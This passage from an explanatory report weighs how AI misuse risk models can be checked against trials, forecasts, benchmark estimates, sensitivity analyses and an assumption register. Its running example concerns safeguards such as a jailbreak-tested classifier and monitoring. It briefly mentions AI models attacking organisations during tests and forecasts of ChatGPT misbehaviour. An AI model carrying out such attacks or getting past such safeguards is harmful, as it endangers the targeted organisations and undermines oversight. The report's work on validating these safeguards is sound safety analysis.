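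On three benchmarks, estimated and true scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the estimates became much worse, which suggests that the panels were using knowledge about the systems and not just patterns in the numbers.

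The stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors were for systems that scored higher than any the panel had seen. This is a serious weakness for risk assessment, because a developer most needs an estimate when its new model is better than all previous ones.

Estimating a benchmark score is also much easier than estimating a loss. The panel had the scores of up to 22 similar systems to work from, but a modeller estimating how many people will attempt a biological attack has no comparable data.

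### Four successes with AI and five without

An experiment can test one step of a risk model directly. Active Site's randomised trial, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, tested whether AI helped 153 novices do biological laboratory work. Of the 77 people with access to AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%).

Let $u$ be the factor by which AI multiplies a novice's chance of success. Because successes were rare, the chance that any one of the nine came from the group with AI is approximately

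$$\frac{77u}{77u + 76}$$

This is about 50% if AI makes no difference, 67% if AI doubles the chance of success, and 84% if AI multiplies it by five. The next table shows how an analyst who initially thought these three possibilities were equally likely would update.

| Factor $u$ | Probability before the trial | Chance that exactly 4 of the 9 had AI | Probability after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
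| 1 | 33% | 24% | 70% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% | 28% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Average $u$ | 2.7 | | 1.4 |

In the running example, an assisted attempt causes harm with probability 0.01. Suppose the analyst calculated this by multiplying an unassisted chance of 0.00375 by the original average of 2.7. The trial would lower that probability to about 0.005, and the estimated number of harmful events a year would also fall from 0.01 to about 0.005.

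The trial is weaker evidence than this halving suggests. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for $u$ runs from about 0.16 to 3.7, so the result makes a fivefold effect unlikely but is compatible with a threefold one. The trial also covered only laboratory work, so it can't test the model's other steps, which an attacker would also have to complete.

It also used models from mid-2025. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that the result no longer applies to the company's current model. The average factor would then be about 2.0, halfway between 2.7 and 1.4, and the estimate would be 0.0076 harmful events a year.

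Evidence from hacking shows how quickly test results can go out of date. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can now do some complex tasks that novices, and even fairly technical people, could not do with 2025 chatbots. RAND adds that such tests leave out the help that AI gives defenders. An analyst who uses only the results for attackers may therefore overstate the increase in risk.

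Experiments would test a risk model better if the modellers published their predictions first. Murray and colleagues hope to do this for trials of AI's effect on hackers, which they expect to provide the least noisy real evidence available. Someone who had predicted a fivefold effect before the laboratory trial would have learned that one step of the model was probably wrong. Without a published prediction, the modeller can adjust that step afterwards and claim that the model fits.

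### Forecasts and what followed

Experts' forecasts of AI capabilities have been easier to check than their forecasts of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biological study, most respondents predicted that AI would match a top team of virologists more than five years later than it did. An error of this kind can matter more than an error in the risk estimates. An analyst who trusted the predicted dates would use the experts' 0.3% annual risk until 2030, which gives a 1.5% chance of a major epidemic over five years. The same experts estimated a 1.5% annual risk if AI had this capability, which gives a 7.3% chance over the same period.

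One poor forecast about one test doesn't show that experts always underestimate AI's progress. It also isn't evidence about whether 1.5% was the right risk to attach to the capability. The risk forecasts are for 2028, and even then a year without an epidemic would barely help decide between 0.3% and 1.5%, because such a year has a 99.7% chance under the lower figure and a 98.5% chance under the higher. It would take about 130 such years to favour the lower figure by five to one, whereas a single epidemic would favour the higher one by the same margin.

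The forecasts of a \$10 billion worm attack in Halstead and Righetti's survey cover 2026, so they can be scored sooner. Halstead and Righetti don't count AI as having reached the capability the survey assumed, so the lower forecasts apply, about 12% from experts and 5% from superforecasters. If the year ends without such an attack, the result will only slightly favor the superforecasters, who gave that outcome about a 95% chance, compared with the experts' 88%.

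The forecast is about a program that spreads by itself and does billions of dollars of damage. In this summer's break-ins, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked particular organisations during tests, so the incidents don't settle the question either, though they are relevant to how capable the models are.

Williams and colleagues' comparison of forecast and observed misbehaviour in ChatGPT is the closest published work to a proper test against outcomes. They found that their simulation remained informative when they started it from public collections of chats instead of OpenAI's private records, so outside researchers could make their own forecasts before a release. These forecasts would predict how often a model misbehaves, and a risk model would need several more steps to estimate the resulting harm.

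### When safeguards hide the answer

In principle, anyone can compare a predicted rise in cybercrime with the crime that follows. One of SaferAI's models predicts substantially more ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can solve all of BountyBench's tasks. Murray and colleagues think the increase would be large enough for security firms to see in their records. They also write that unchanged yearly figures would be significant evidence against a model that had predicted ten times as much damage.

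The researchers who built the models acknowledge that cause and effect would be hard to separate, because AI capabilities keep changing while the attacks are being counted. The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, so if the predicted attacks don't occur, the models may be wrong or the safeguards may have worked.

The running example has the same ambiguity. The company expects 2 harmful events a year without safeguards and 0.01 with them. If the true figure without safeguards were 20, the same 200-fold reduction would leave 0.1 expected events a year, and the company would still have a 74% chance of going three years without one. Its clean record therefore can't reveal a tenfold error in the part of the model that describes attackers. To test that part, researchers would need trials with unguarded models, or data on crimes committed with models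 that anyone can download and modify.

Driverless cars would make a cleaner test because they travel far enough for crashes to be counted. If an operator predicted 2 injury crashes per million miles and its cars then drove 50 million miles, it should expect about 100 crashes. Chance alone would rarely take the number outside 80 to 120, so an error of even 50% would be obvious. Comparing the cars with human drivers would not test the prediction, because they could crash half as often as people do and still crash twice as often as predicted. Even an accurate crash prediction would be little help in judging a model of deliberate misuse, where the risk depends on what a few attackers decide to do.

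### Sensitivity tests, back-tests and a register of assumptions

The 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper did not agree on what would make an AI risk model good enough to use, but they proposed several partial tests.

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. In the running example, losing account screening would double the estimate, losing monitoring would multiply it by five, and losing the classifier would multiply it by twenty. The company therefore has the most to gain from checking the classifier's figure. The workshop also suggested using Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it, to see whether the same inputs still matter most when different experts supply the numbers. Both methods work only on inputs already in the model, so neither would reveal a missing route.

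To partially validate a model, researchers would test one part of it against a trial, as with the laboratory study. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial's results with the model's estimate before using those results to update the model.

Back-testing means giving a model only the information available at some past date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Flood risk analysts can do this with flood records. Human experts find it hard to ignore what they already know, as the later Shuttle models showed. Simulated experts may have an advantage, because a language model can't have learned about events after its training data ends. Lorenz and Fritz relied on this when they chose human studies published after the training cutoff for their two cyberattack comparisons. Back-testing would still need a record of outcomes, which doesn't exist for catastrophic misuse.

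Workshop participants considered it more practical to track a model's assumptions. A register would list the evidence for each assumption, how confident the analyst is in it, and what should prompt a review. Participants generally thought updates should follow new evidence, not just a fixed timetable.

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 serious attempts a year | Usage logs and reports on attackers | Low | A new kind of attack campaign |
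| The classifier misses 5% of attempts | A red-team test of the current version | Medium | A new jailbreak or a change to the classifier |
| The classifier is off 5% of the time | 4 lapses in 80 random audits | Medium | A change in how engineers install updates |
| An assisted attempt causes harm 1% of the time | Expert judgement and a trial of mid-2025 models | Low | The release of a much more capable model |

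A register helps the company notice when one of these numbers is out of date, though it doesn't make any of them more accurate. If the company released a new model and left the 1% unchanged, anyone reading the last row could see that the evidence came from an older model.
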